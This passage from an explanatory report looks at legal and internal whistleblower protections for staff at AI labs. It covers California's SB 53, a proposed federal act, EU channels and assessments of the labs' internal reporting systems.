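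The law also protects only reports made to certain people, such as the state's attorney general, federal authorities or a manager who can act on the report. It would not normally cover an employee who went to Axios or an outside safety group. Employees who call a reporter have often lost faith in the official routes, so the law is least useful to the most frustrated employees.

The proposed federal act would cover more people, including contractors and former staff, and would stop companies from making employees waive their rights. Senators from both parties introduced it in 2025, but Congress has not passed it. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that another Senate draft would override state AI laws, which could reduce protection. It is unclear whether SB 53's whistleblower rules would survive.

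In Europe, the EU's general whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, and they can go straight to the authorities. The EU's AI Office also accepts anonymous reports about AI models through an online tool. But most lab staff work in the United States, where European law may do little for an engineer who loses her job.

### Channels inside labs

Most people who speak up try internal channels first. *Call on AI companies* cites figures from the US financial regulator showing that three-quarters of the whistleblowers it rewarded had first raised the problem inside their organisation. All six named whistleblowers in AIWI's collection did the same. These figures show that internal channels sometimes fail, but not how often, because they leave out people who had no reason to go further once their company fixed the problem.

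AIWI's *AI labs' internal channels* reviewed seven internal reporting channels and found that they varied widely in what staff could report, how well staff were protected and how independent the investigators were. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) scored eight companies. Three received full marks for explicitly protecting staff who report breaches of the company's safety commitments, and the other five received zero. All eight received zero for regular training on how to raise concerns and for outside certification that the system works. A low score may partly reflect how little a company has published.

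Training is one of the few measures here that could help before anyone decides to speak. An employee who has seen examples of reportable faults is less likely to dismiss one as a quirk. She could also learn that she may ask whether something is serious without making a formal accusation. SB 53 helps less at that stage, because it protects her only if she has reasonable cause to believe there is a danger, and someone still unsure may prefer to wait.

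Who receives the report also matters. Some companies told the Future of Life Institute that staff can go to a board member or an independent third party as well as a manager (*Indicator Whistleblowing policies*, 2025). A manager whose team built the model has the same reasons as the team to think a fault minor, while an outside investigator would at least have different biases.

Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that Anthropic has published its whistleblowing policy without pressure from regulators or a scandal. Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, welcomed this and wanted labs to go further by publishing how often staff use their channels and what happens to each report. Those figures would be hard to interpret on their own, since two labs could each receive 20 reports even if many more staff stayed silent at one than at the other. A lab could make the figures informative by also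 surveying staff anonymously that year and publishing how many said they had seen a serious danger and told no one.
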